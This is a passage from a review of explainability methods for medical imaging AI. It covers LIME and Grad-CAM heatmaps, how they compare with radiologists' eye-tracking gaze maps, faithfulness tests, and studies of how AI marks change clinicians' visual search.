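When an explanation looks wrong, the explanation method may be at fault rather than the model. Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, in *ExpLIMEable*, built a display for examining this problem in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. For an image, their version of LIME has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels.
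2. Make many copies of the image and black out randomly chosen segments in each.
3. Run the model on every copy, then fit a simple formula that estimates the model's score from the segments left visible: $\text{score} \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_k z_k$, where $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if it is black.
4. Colour each segment according to its weight $w_j$, with green for segments that support the prediction and red for those that support a different one.

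LIME can explain the same model's score for the same scan differently depending on how the scan is divided into segments. For example, a model might give a brain scan a tumour score of 0.9 if any part of the tumour is visible and 0.2 if all of it is hidden. If one segment contains exactly the tumour, that segment gets a weight of 0.7 and turns bright green. If the segment also contains a third of the healthy brain, all of that tissue turns equally green. If the tumour is split into four segments, hiding one changes the score only when the other three are hidden too. If LIME blacks out each segment half the time, the other three are all hidden in one case out of eight, so each segment's weight is only about 0.09 and the tumour hardly seems to matter.

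ExpLIMEable lets users see such differences on real scans. Its model sorts brain MRI images into three tumour types or healthy, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on validation images. For each of six scans, the display offers 36 ready-made explanations, with each row varying one setting. Users can also change the settings and generate their own explanations. Laguna and colleagues describe a scenario in which large segments make most of the brain, including tissue that seems healthy, count as evidence for a tumour. They tentatively suggest that LIME is more stable when one segment contains the whole tumour. This is hard to apply to a new scan, because someone has to know where the tumour is before choosing the segments.

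The display is mainly for machine-learning experts. A simpler version lets clinicians upload a scan and get one explanation with default settings, but it didn't yet work reliably in the published prototype. It also doesn't show how other settings would change the explanation, so a clinician who saw only that version would have no reason to suspect that the explanation could have looked different.

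Laguna and colleagues hope that clinicians will eventually choose settings that give a faithful explanation matching their own understanding, but these two aims can conflict. If a doctor adjusts the segments until the green area covers what they consider the tumour, the picture mostly reflects the doctor's opinion. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar concern, raised in a questionnaire with 27 machine-learning practitioners, that people who steer a model's training through a display may "fish" for the results they want.

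### Proposals from 2025

Teams can prevent such fishing by deciding what counts as good enough before looking at the results. *Trust at every step* (Antweiler and Fuchs, 2025) proposes four checkpoints, called trust quality gates, for teams that develop clinical software. The gates cover the data, the model, how easily clinicians can use the display, and how the clinician and the software share the decision. At each gate, the team states a claim, sets a requirement and collects evidence. For example, the team might claim that predictions are consistent across patient groups, require that accuracy vary by less than 5%, and collect test results as evidence. A chart can make those results easy to check.

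Antweiler and Fuchs distinguish trust, a person's feeling, from trustworthiness, a set of properties that others can verify. Their gates mostly test trustworthiness. The distinction is useful for the emergency department's model, where requiring every input to be available before the admission decision would have stopped the leak even if nobody had noticed an odd explanation. But a gate only catches faults that someone wrote a requirement for, and the team still has to choose sensible thresholds. Antweiler and Fuchs draw on 62 publications and three of their own projects, and they leave empirical validation of the gates to future work.

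Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, traces trust through five levels of building a model: the raw data, the processed data, the learning method, the particular trained model, and the evaluation together with users' expectations. A fault at an early level affects everything after it. For example, a researcher who answered the earlier questionnaire had used wrist sensors on people with Parkinson's disease, and the model had counted activities such as cutting grass as tremor. A display of the model's final output would probably not reveal this mistake.

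Chatzimparmpas presents dashboards for the stages of building a model. One of them, HardVis, deals with training data in which some categories are rare, as many diseases are. It suggests which common cases to remove and where to add rare ones, and the user inspects the suggestions before accepting them. AI experts and domain experts assessed the dashboards. These are general tools for building models and don't help a clinician with a particular patient.

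Prince, Hankinson and Görg, in *A Visual Analytics Framework for Assessing Interactive AI for Clinical Decision Support*, study the clinicians as well as the model. Their display, made for people who evaluate medical AI, combines survey answers, click records and the clinicians' agreement with the AI, following the DECIDE-AI guidelines for early clinical tests. They tried it on data from six specialists who had spent 30 minutes each marking 11 features of a childhood brain tumour, with and without AI support.

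The specialists could use a passive assistant, which flagged any answer that differed from the model's prediction, or a direct assistant, which listed all the predictions along with similar patients. They used the direct assistant less, probably because it required unfamiliar comparisons, according to Prince and colleagues. There also seemed to be two types of user: moderately numerate people who struggled to navigate the software, and highly numerate people who found it inconsistent. With only six participants, though, these types may do little more than describe individuals. A more useful finding was that the model's predictions closely matched the judgments of the one expert who had labelled its data, so it may have learned that expert's habits.

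### Whether a few collaborators are enough

| Work | Intended users | Who tried it | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Data scientists and medical experts | One machine-learning expert and one doctor, both co-authors | Faults in the model and data |
| Kwon and colleagues | Clinical researchers | Nine clinical researchers | Opinions from interviews of about an hour |
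| Rind and colleagues | Gait clinicians | Two clinicians, both co-authors | Plausibility of explanations for 16 legs, and opinions |
| Laguna and colleagues | Mainly machine-learning experts | No user study | Two example scenarios |
| Antweiler and Fuchs | Development teams | The researchers, in three of their own projects | Descriptions and general feedback |
| Prince and colleagues | Evaluators of medical AI | The researchers, with data from six clinicians | Patterns in surveys, clicks and agreement |

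None of this work shows that an interactive display improved anyone's diagnoses. Several of the people who tried the tools had helped to design them, which may have biased them in the tools' favour. Rind and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for studies with other clinicians. In the wider field, 196 (36%) of the 542 papers on visualization and trust in AI that Chatzimparmpas categorised had no evaluation.

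Defenders of these tools can reply that their main purpose is to find faults before a model reaches patients, which takes far fewer people. The emergency-department study is good evidence for this purpose, despite having only two expert users. Anyone with access to the hospital's records can check for the leak by looking at when doctors entered the diagnoses, and the result doesn't depend on whether a co-author noticed it first.

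The reply doesn't cover everything the researchers claim, though. Rind and colleagues conclude that displays like theirs are essential for gaining confidence in machine learning in the clinic, but evidence from two collaborators who distrusted half the explanations can't establish that. It's unclear how much the displays help people find faults. A careful analyst might have suspected the emergency model without a display, because its AUC jumped from 0.68 to 0.88. Displays can also raise false alarms, and the suspicion about correctly classified legs may have been one. Researchers could test the displays directly, without involving patients, by planting known faults in some models and leaving others sound. One group would inspect the models with the display and another without it, and the researchers would count how many faults each group found and how many sound models it rejected.

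## Comparing model heatmaps with radiologists' gaze

The clinicians who tried gaitXplorer judged its highlights by comparing them with the parts of the curve they would have used themselves. Researchers can quantify that kind of comparison with an eye tracker, as Dmitriev and colleagues set out to do for pancreatic cysts. They turn the recording of a radiologist's gaze into a map and calculate how closely a model's heatmap matches it. What the two maps measure determines whether a close match means that the model analyzes images the way a radiologist does.

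### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from the feature maps in one of a convolutional network's last layers. These maps are coarse grids that show where each learned pattern appears. Some patterns raise the score for a diagnosis, some lower it, and many barely affect it.

To tell these apart, Grad-CAM uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if one value in a feature map rose slightly. Let $y^c$ be the network's raw score for diagnosis $c$, and let $F^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The method has three steps:

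1. Average the gradient over each feature map to get one weight for that map: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
3. Keep the positive values and set the negative ones to zero: $M^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right)$.

Take an invented network with only two feature maps and an image divided into four regions:

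| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map (weight 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second feature map (weight −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Heatmap (share of the total) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second pattern counts against the diagnosis. The first pattern is weaker in region C than in region A, but C is just as bright because it lacks the second pattern. A clinician who saw only the heatmap couldn't tell that the two regions were bright for different reasons.

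Heatmaps are also much coarser than they look. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network that reduces a 320-by-320-pixel chest X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid. Each value therefore covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, and the smooth edges on the screen come from software that interpolates between the values.

They also point out that in many networks, the heatmap can't independently check whether the diagnosis score is right. These networks end by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. The values in the weighted sum of the feature maps, before the negative ones are removed, therefore add up to the score itself, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap shows how that score is spread over the image.

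### From eye movements to a gaze map

*Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), a study of radiologists viewing real and synthetic chest X-rays, used an eye tracker that recorded gaze position 500 times a second. The eye alternates between fixations, when it rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Software separates the two by speed. The study counted a period as a fixation if the eye moved at less than 30 degrees per second and its acceleration stayed below a limit.

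Researchers then draw a soft round spot at each fixation, make it stronger the longer the fixation lasted, and add up the spots. If fixation $n$ lasted $d_n$ seconds at position $x_n$, the gaze map at position $x$ is

$$G(x) = \sum_n d_n \, e^{-\lVert x - x_n\rVert^2 / 2s^2}$$

where $s$ sets the width of the spots. A common choice for $s$ is one degree of visual angle, or about 9 mm on a screen 50 cm away, to allow for uncertainty about exactly where the person was looking.

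The definition of a fixation affects the result. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, recorded two radiologists reading knee X-rays and found that simple speed thresholds worked poorly, because the readers had different habits and sat at different distances from the screen. They measured how far the gaze moved between samples within windows of two-thirds of a second, and discarded the windows that looked like searching. (The paper contradicts itself about which side of its threshold counts as a fixation.) Filtering raised the overlap between the gaze maps and boxes drawn around the abnormalities (the area both cover divided by the area either covers) from 31.9% to 40.2%, so even a filtered gaze map is a rough guide to where the disease is.

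### Measuring the match

Suppose a radiologist divides their viewing time among the four regions in the proportions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The simplest way to compare this with the heatmap (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) is the correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

where $g_i$ and $m_i$ are the gaze and heatmap values in region $i$, and $\bar g$ and $\bar m$ are their averages. Both averages are 0.25. The gaze values differ from the average by 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15, and the heatmap values by 0.15, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.15. Multiplying these pairs and adding up the products gives 0.03, the denominator is $\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.09} \approx 0.0995$, and $r$ is about 0.30. The two maps agree about A, but the heatmap is bright at C, where the radiologist hardly looked, and dim at B, where they looked quite a lot.

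Researchers also use the AUC, here comparing places in the image instead of patients. The first place is chosen at random in proportion to the gaze, so A comes up half the time, and the second is chosen with every part of the image equally likely. The AUC is the probability that the heatmap is brighter at the first place, with ties counting as half. In the example, the first place falls in a bright region (A or C) 60% of the time and the second does 50% of the time, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55.

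Radiologists spend most of their time on the lungs and heart in every chest X-ray, so a heatmap that covers the middle of the picture will score well on both measures even if it is the same for every patient. Shuffled measures correct for this by using the average gaze map across all patients. The shuffled AUC picks its comparison place from the average map rather than evenly across the picture. The shuffled correlation subtracts the heatmap's correlation with the average map from its correlation with this patient's gaze.

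If the average gaze in the example is (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the shuffled AUC is 0.45 and the shuffled correlation is about −0.18, both worse than a random heatmap would get. These scores are low because the radiologist looked at A less than usual and at B more than usual, and the heatmap did not reflect this. Its ordinary scores were higher because it highlighted A, where radiologists usually look.

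The score for how closely a model's heatmap matches a radiologist's gaze also needs a benchmark, because radiologists differ from each other in where they look. The usual benchmark is the score that one radiologist's gaze map gets when compared with other radiologists' maps.

### Five radiologists and 91 chest X-rays

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) applied all four measures to 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while dictating a report. They believed this was the first such quantitative comparison on chest X-rays.

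The researchers trained two types of network to recognise 14 labels. One type had attention gates, which calculate a number for each position in the image and multiply the feature maps by it, so that some positions count for less in later calculations. These numbers form an attention map, which the researchers could compare directly with gaze. They also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for both types of network. They used an outline of the chest, which contains no information about disease, as a simple baseline.

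| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | AUC | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the chest | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | about 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, no attention gates | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |
| Better of two attention maps | 0.359 | 0.684 | −0.007 | 0.522 |

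Plain correlation is nearly useless here, because an outline of the chest matches a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze does. On the shuffled correlation, Grad-CAM with attention gates scores about the same as the human baseline (0.029 against 0.028). Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps excel at highlighting the areas of each X-ray that radiologists look at more than usual. That seems too generous, because both scores are barely above zero, which is what a random map would score. On the shuffled AUC, the radiologists score clearly higher than the heatmaps.

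On the 74 abnormal X-rays alone, the shuffled correlations rose to 0.048 for radiologists and 0.045 for Grad-CAM, while on the 17 normal ones both were slightly negative. This makes sense because an abnormality gives everyone a reason to look at the same unusual place.

Grad-CAM makes a separate heatmap for each label, and the closest match to radiologists' gaze came from averaging all 14 equally, including those for diseases the model considered absent. Clinicians would not normally see this average beside a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that it matched best because radiologists have to check for every abnormality. If so, a heatmap for a single diagnosis should differ from gaze even when the model and the heatmap are both working properly.

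### Training a model on gaze

Some researchers use gaze as training data, so that the heatmap matches it by design. In the knee study, Wang and colleagues trained networks to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. To the usual penalty for a wrong grade they added a penalty for any difference between the network's activation map $A$ (a close relative of Grad-CAM) and the gaze map $G$:

$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y}\left(A_{xy} - G_{xy}\right)^2 + \log\sigma$$

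Here $X$ and $Y$ are the dimensions of the maps. The network learns $\sigma$ along with its other parameters. A larger $\sigma$ weakens the penalty, which is useful when a mismatch only reflects one radiologist's habits. The $\log\sigma$ term keeps the network from avoiding the penalty by making $\sigma$ very large.

With 200 training images, adding 100 gaze maps raised the accuracy of a small network from 44.7% to 49.9%. With 1,000 training images, the gain shrank to 2.4 points. A larger network improved from 61.6% to 64.9% with 100 gaze maps, but reached only 61.7% with 200 gaze maps. Overall, boxes drawn around the abnormalities helped about as much as gaze did, although recording gaze took 31% to 60% less time than drawing them. The benefit probably came more from marking roughly where the disease was than from anything special about how radiologists search.

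*Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to stop networks from relying on image backgrounds. The team used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information between them. Their version kept the 49 of the 196 patches that radiologists had looked at most and hid the others until the last layer. On mammograms, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.8%, a difference of about eight test images. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.741.

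The team then inspected Grad-CAM heatmaps for 410 mammograms and judged that gaze had improved 264 of them, often by moving the bright area from the background into the breast. This suggests the masks worked as intended. But the team was judging its own method, and it assumed that Grad-CAM correctly shows what a network uses.

The largest recent project of this kind is GazeX, described in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026). GazeX is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, in this case chest X-ray reports and answers to questions. Lee, Jing and colleagues trained it on eye recordings from five radiologists, and it learned where radiologists look in an image and in what order.

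The GazeX team first checked whether radiologists' gaze followed a shared pattern that a model could learn. All five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays, and the average correlation between their gaze paths was 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. The radiologists looked longest at the lungs and heart. The team fairly calls the agreement moderate, although much of it may arise because everyone looks at the middle of the chest.

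The team then gave GazeX the findings and had it predict where radiologists would look for each one. Its predictions correlated with the radiologists' gaze at about 0.63 in both directions. Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, reached 0.44 and 0.37 after some training on the same kind of gaze locations. So GazeX's more elaborate training did teach it to imitate gaze.

The similarity scores between whole maps reach 0.89 between GazeX and a radiologist, and average over 0.90 between radiologists. These are cosine similarities, which don't subtract each map's average and tend to be high whenever both maps contain only positive values. The four-region example has a cosine similarity of 0.80, even though its correlation is only 0.30.

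Gaze training also seems to have improved the reports. When Lee and colleagues removed any one of the three gaze-related parts of the training, the model's findings became less accurate, most of all without the parts that teach the path and the order of inspection. Training the same parts on scrambled gaze would be a stricter test, because it would separate the effect of the radiologists' eye movements from that of extra training.

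One proposed use of GazeX's predicted gaze path is to let clinicians check that the model has covered the whole image. Reader studies have not yet measured how this affects reporting time, missed findings or false alarms. The path also may not explain the diagnosis. GazeX learned to produce it just as it learned to produce sentences, so it could draw a perfect path over the lungs while basing its diagnosis on something else.

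*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) similarly overinterprets the heatmaps of CoGaze, another gaze-trained model. The model's predicted heatmaps resemble radiologists' gaze, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps fall on the parts of the lung where collapse or tuberculosis usually appears. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's attention follows expert diagnostic reasoning, but the heatmaps show only that the locations are similar.

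### Scrolling through a CT scan

All these comparisons used flat images. In *GazeDx*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2016) explain that the usual division of eye movements into fixations and saccades doesn't work for scrolling through the slices of a CT scan, because it only describes movement across a single picture. A radiologist can keep looking at one point on the screen while the pancreas appears, changes shape and disappears there. This would count as one long fixation, even though the radiologist has examined dozens of different places.

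Song and colleagues avoided the problem by building a gaze map for each slice from the raw samples instead of from fixations. Their interactive display let two experienced radiologists compare how 14 colleagues had read two patients' scans. It also recorded the brightness and contrast settings, because chest radiologists change these to see different tissues. Two readers can therefore look at the same spot on the same slice and see different things, which a gaze map alone wouldn't show.

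Radiologists also scroll in different ways. "Drillers" keep their eyes on a small area and move quickly through the slices, while "scanners" search each slice widely before moving on. Anikina and colleagues cite earlier research in which drillers found more lung nodules, but also a study of 3D breast images that found no difference in accuracy. In their own pilot, two radiologists read the same three CT scans of the pancreas. One behaved mostly like a scanner and returned to the pancreas about 58 times per scan. The other returned about 28 times and fitted neither description.

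The two radiologists also differed in how much of the pancreas they looked at directly. On one scan, one covered 30.3% and the other 45.8%, but their coverage was much closer on the other two. Neither looked directly at more than half of the pancreas in any shared scan, although peripheral vision takes in more than a gaze map shows. If a network's heatmap is bright where neither looked directly, it's hard to say whether the network was wrong or the radiologists had already seen enough.

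*CT-ScanGaze* (2025) contains gaze recordings from two radiologists reading chest and abdominal scans. They often went through all the slices and then moved back and forth over suspicious areas. The total viewing time for each slice therefore doesn't distinguish a first pass from a return to something worrying.

Empty space also distorts the scores. If the four-region example had four more regions of air around the body, where neither map has any weight, the correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.69, even though the agreement inside the body would be the same. A CT scan contains a lot of space that is useful to neither a radiologist nor a model, so a score means little unless the researchers say which part of the volume they included.

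### Looking is not using

Even a perfectly measured gaze map shows only where a radiologist looked, not what persuaded them. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) describes a model that predicts the purpose of each fixation, but acknowledges that nobody can observe intention directly in eye-tracking data. A long fixation could mean that the radiologist has found a tumour or is ruling one out.

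Viewing time can also be a poor measure of importance. In mammography research by Kundel and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, readers located 57% of cancers within the first second. If they spent the next 20 seconds checking the rest of the breast, most of the weight in the gaze map would be on normal tissue.

It also matters whose gaze is used. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviews 31 medical imaging studies that combined the two. Most used X-rays, and many recorded only one radiologist, so a model could match that person's habits but not other radiologists'. *AutoSIGHT* (2025), which describes a system for grading expertise from eye movements, warns that training on people of varying skill can push a model towards features an expert would dismiss.

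A model's heatmap may also differ from a radiologist's gaze because the model uses useful evidence that people tend to overlook, such as sun damage in the skin around a lesion. Or the model may use evidence that works only in one dataset. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a well-known collection of brain MRI slices, in which a model could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it. Some of the clues came from the surrounding anatomy and from the choice of slice to represent each patient. A mismatch with the radiologist's gaze doesn't by itself show which kind of evidence a model is using, or whether to trust it.

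A match between heatmap and gaze can also mislead, because the network may be responding to something else in the same place, or the heatmap may not show what the network used. Eye tracking can't detect an unfaithful heatmap because it only measures where the radiologist looks. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or the image and observing the effect.

### Testing the heatmap against the model

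In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check: replace a trained network's learned weights with random ones and make the heatmap again. A heatmap that shows what the network has learned should change completely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) summarises their finding that some methods could be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels in its training data. Heatmaps from these methods may mostly trace the edges in the image, which can look convincing on a scan because organs and lesions have edges.

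In 2021, Arun and colleagues applied such tests to medical images and found that several methods failed on localisation, robustness or repeatability. The following year, Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. According to *AutoSIGHT*, Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven did poorly compared with the radiologists.

The randomisation check catches only severe failures. Both networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested in 2026 passed it. When they randomised the final layer of their convolutional network, the new Grad-CAM heatmaps had a correlation of just 0.03 with the old ones. The low correlation shows that the heatmaps depend on what the network learned, but not that they highlight the right parts of the image.

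Deletion tests try to check whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. Researchers hide the patches of an image one group at a time, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and record the model's confidence in its answer after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the brightest patches first, so a faithful heatmap should give a large area under the curve.

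The difficult part of a deletion test is deciding how to hide a patch. Poolpol and colleagues ran these tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They either painted patches black or excluded them from the transformer's calculations. HiResCAM in the table is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Order in which patches were hidden | Area with black patches | Area with excluded patches |
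|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When patches were blacked out, following a heatmap was hardly better than hiding patches at random. This is probably because black squares make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence collapses whichever patches are hidden first. When patches were excluded instead, both methods clearly beat the random order. A test with only black patches could therefore have suggested that none of these heatmaps was faithful. The model was right for only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for better models, but the problem with black patches probably does.

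Akter and colleagues used such tests to check whether better-placed heatmaps are also more faithful. They trained two networks to recognise three types of brain tumour, one normally and one with an extra penalty that made its Grad-CAM heatmaps move with the image, so that flipping the scan would flip the heatmap. The brightest point fell inside the tumour in 27.2% of images for the normal network and 36.0% for the one trained with the penalty, and the share of the heatmap's total weight inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

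There is no consistent evidence that the second network's heatmaps describe its calculations more faithfully. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third test gave 0.57 for both networks. A radiologist would probably still prefer the second network's heatmaps. Gaze-supervised training also changes heatmaps to look more sensible, so it too might make them more appealing without making them more faithful. The experiment used one dataset and one type of network, so it can't rule out a real gain in faithfulness elsewhere.

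The results for pituitary tumours are especially odd. The normal network classified about 95% of them correctly, yet the brightest point of the heatmap was inside the tumour only 7% of the time. The heatmap doesn't show whether Grad-CAM failed to capture what the network used or the network was relying on clues outside the tumour, as the earlier work on these images suggests it could.

### Whether a sensible heatmap means a correct answer

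A clinician with one patient needs to know whether a heatmap in a plausible place means the diagnosis is more likely to be right. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, then tested both models on images from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

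The first test was whether the heatmaps pointed to the right place. For 57.5% of 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the outlined area 88.8% of the time. The results varied widely by disease. The convolutional network's heatmaps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the NIH, perhaps because the target is so big, but located thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

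The researchers then looked at every finding that a model reported as present. Between 47% and 66% of these were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to catch. They scored each heatmap by its enrichment, which is the share of the heatmap inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If 90% of the heatmap lies in a chest that fills 60% of the picture, the enrichment is 1.5. An AUC then gives the probability that a correct finding scores higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. These are the figures for the convolutional network:

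| Hospital | AUC using the heatmap's enrichment | AUC using the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (where it was trained) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence here means how far the model's output was above its threshold for reporting the finding. It predicted errors only modestly well, but at every hospital it did so better than the heatmap. Combining the two didn't help, and in Hanoi it made error detection worse. The rule for combining them was learned from the NIH data, where more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors, whereas in Hanoi they were associated with fewer.

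Chapagai and colleagues explain the failure convincingly. When a model confidently reports a disease that isn't there, it has found strong evidence for that disease somewhere in the image, usually in the chest, just as when the model is right. The approach also failed with two other explanation methods, including LIME.

Enrichment is a crude measure, though. A heatmap over the wrong lung gets full credit because it is still inside the chest, but a radiologist would notice the error. The study also had no human readers, so it can't show whether radiologists would catch errors that enrichment misses. It does show that a heatmap in roughly the right part of the body is no reason to believe the finding.

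Heatmaps may be more useful for checking a model across many patients. At Stanford, the convolutional network's heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, so a hospital could monitor such changes as a sign that its images differ from the training data. However, the transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated on the chest overall, and neither change showed whether the diagnoses had become less reliable. The hospital would still need radiologists to label some of its X-rays to find that out.

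## How AI marks change where clinicians look

Researchers can also use eye tracking to study how AI marks affect clinicians. They record where clinicians look as they read images with and without the marks, then compare the recordings. A difference shows that the marks influenced the search, even when the clinician reaches the same diagnosis both times.

### Three measures

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) used the three most common measures on chest X-rays. Time to first fixation is how long the reader's gaze takes to reach the lesion. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends there. They counted a margin of about one degree around the lesion as part of it, because sharp vision extends slightly beyond the point of gaze. Coverage is the share of the image the reader examined. To calculate it, they divided the lungs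 into small squares and counted those the gaze path crossed or nearly touched.

Each of these measures can be a good or bad sign. A long dwell time could mean that the reader is checking carefully, or that a mark is holding their attention on something obvious. Low coverage saves time if the skipped tissue is healthy, but it can mean a missed cancer if it isn't. Gaze results are therefore most useful alongside accuracy, preferably with separate figures for lesions the software marked and lesions it missed.

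### Early experiments with letters and polyps

In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) gave 47 people an artificial task: finding the letter T among Ls on a noisy background. A simulated CAD system marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

Participants who saw the marks searched less of the image and were more likely to miss a T that the system hadn't marked. According to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, the researchers concluded that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty". Drew told the trade news site AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that extra information ought to improve performance, but that studies typically found smaller benefits from CAD than he would predict. Incomplete searching could be part of the reason. However, the participants were not radiologists, who learn to search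 a whole image.

*The effect of computer-aided detection markers on visual search and reader performance* (Helbren, Fanshawe and colleagues) tested 42 medical readers, 17 of them experienced, on CT colonography, also known as virtual colonoscopy. The readers watched video fly-throughs from 15 examinations, each containing one polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The researchers made two videos of each examination, one with a CAD mark and one without. A polyp may be visible only briefly in a fly-through, so finding it quickly matters more than on a still image.

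*CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) reports that CAD marks cut the median time for readers' eyes to reach a polyp from 0.58 to 0.48 seconds and raised correct identifications from 74% to 87%. The marks also held inexperienced readers' attention for longer. The researchers worried that readers watching a marked polyp might miss an unmarked one on the screen at the same time, the drawback that Drew and colleagues had found. They couldn't test this because no video had a second polyp.

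### Mammograms with current software

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) reported a larger test with a commercial AI system. Twelve breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions, with 4 to 32 years of experience, read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer. They read every case with and without the system, which scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

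| Average over the 12 radiologists | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.93 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.7% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 91.1% | 89.0% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 30.8 s | 29.4 s | 0.33 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.8 s | 3.4 s | 0.13 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 5.4 s | 4.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of the breast covered | 9.5% | 11.1% | 0.004 |

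The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. By that standard, there is evidence that the AUC improved, but not that sensitivity or specificity did. This can happen because the AUC reflects how suspicious the radiologists were of each case as well as their final yes-or-no decision. Sensitivity may well have improved too, since they recognised cancer in 785 of 900 readings with the AI and 735 without it.

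With AI, the radiologists spent a second longer on true lesions and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. That's reasonable if "efficient" means better detection in about the same time, but the AI did not make reading faster. The study also found no sign that radiologists reached the lesion sooner, unlike the readers in the colonography study.

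In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move through clearly normal cases more quickly, while high scores prompted a second look. Such reassurance is useful when the software is right, as it usually was in this test. Jeremy Wolfe, who had worked on the letter experiment, pointed out in an editorial that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it. He concluded that they "could have had more faith in this AI", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

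Half the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 0.4% in the North American screening population that Wolfe uses as an example. Wolfe warns that readers miss more when disease is rarer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Radiologists in a real screening programme might therefore search quite differently after a low score.

### When the software misses the cancer

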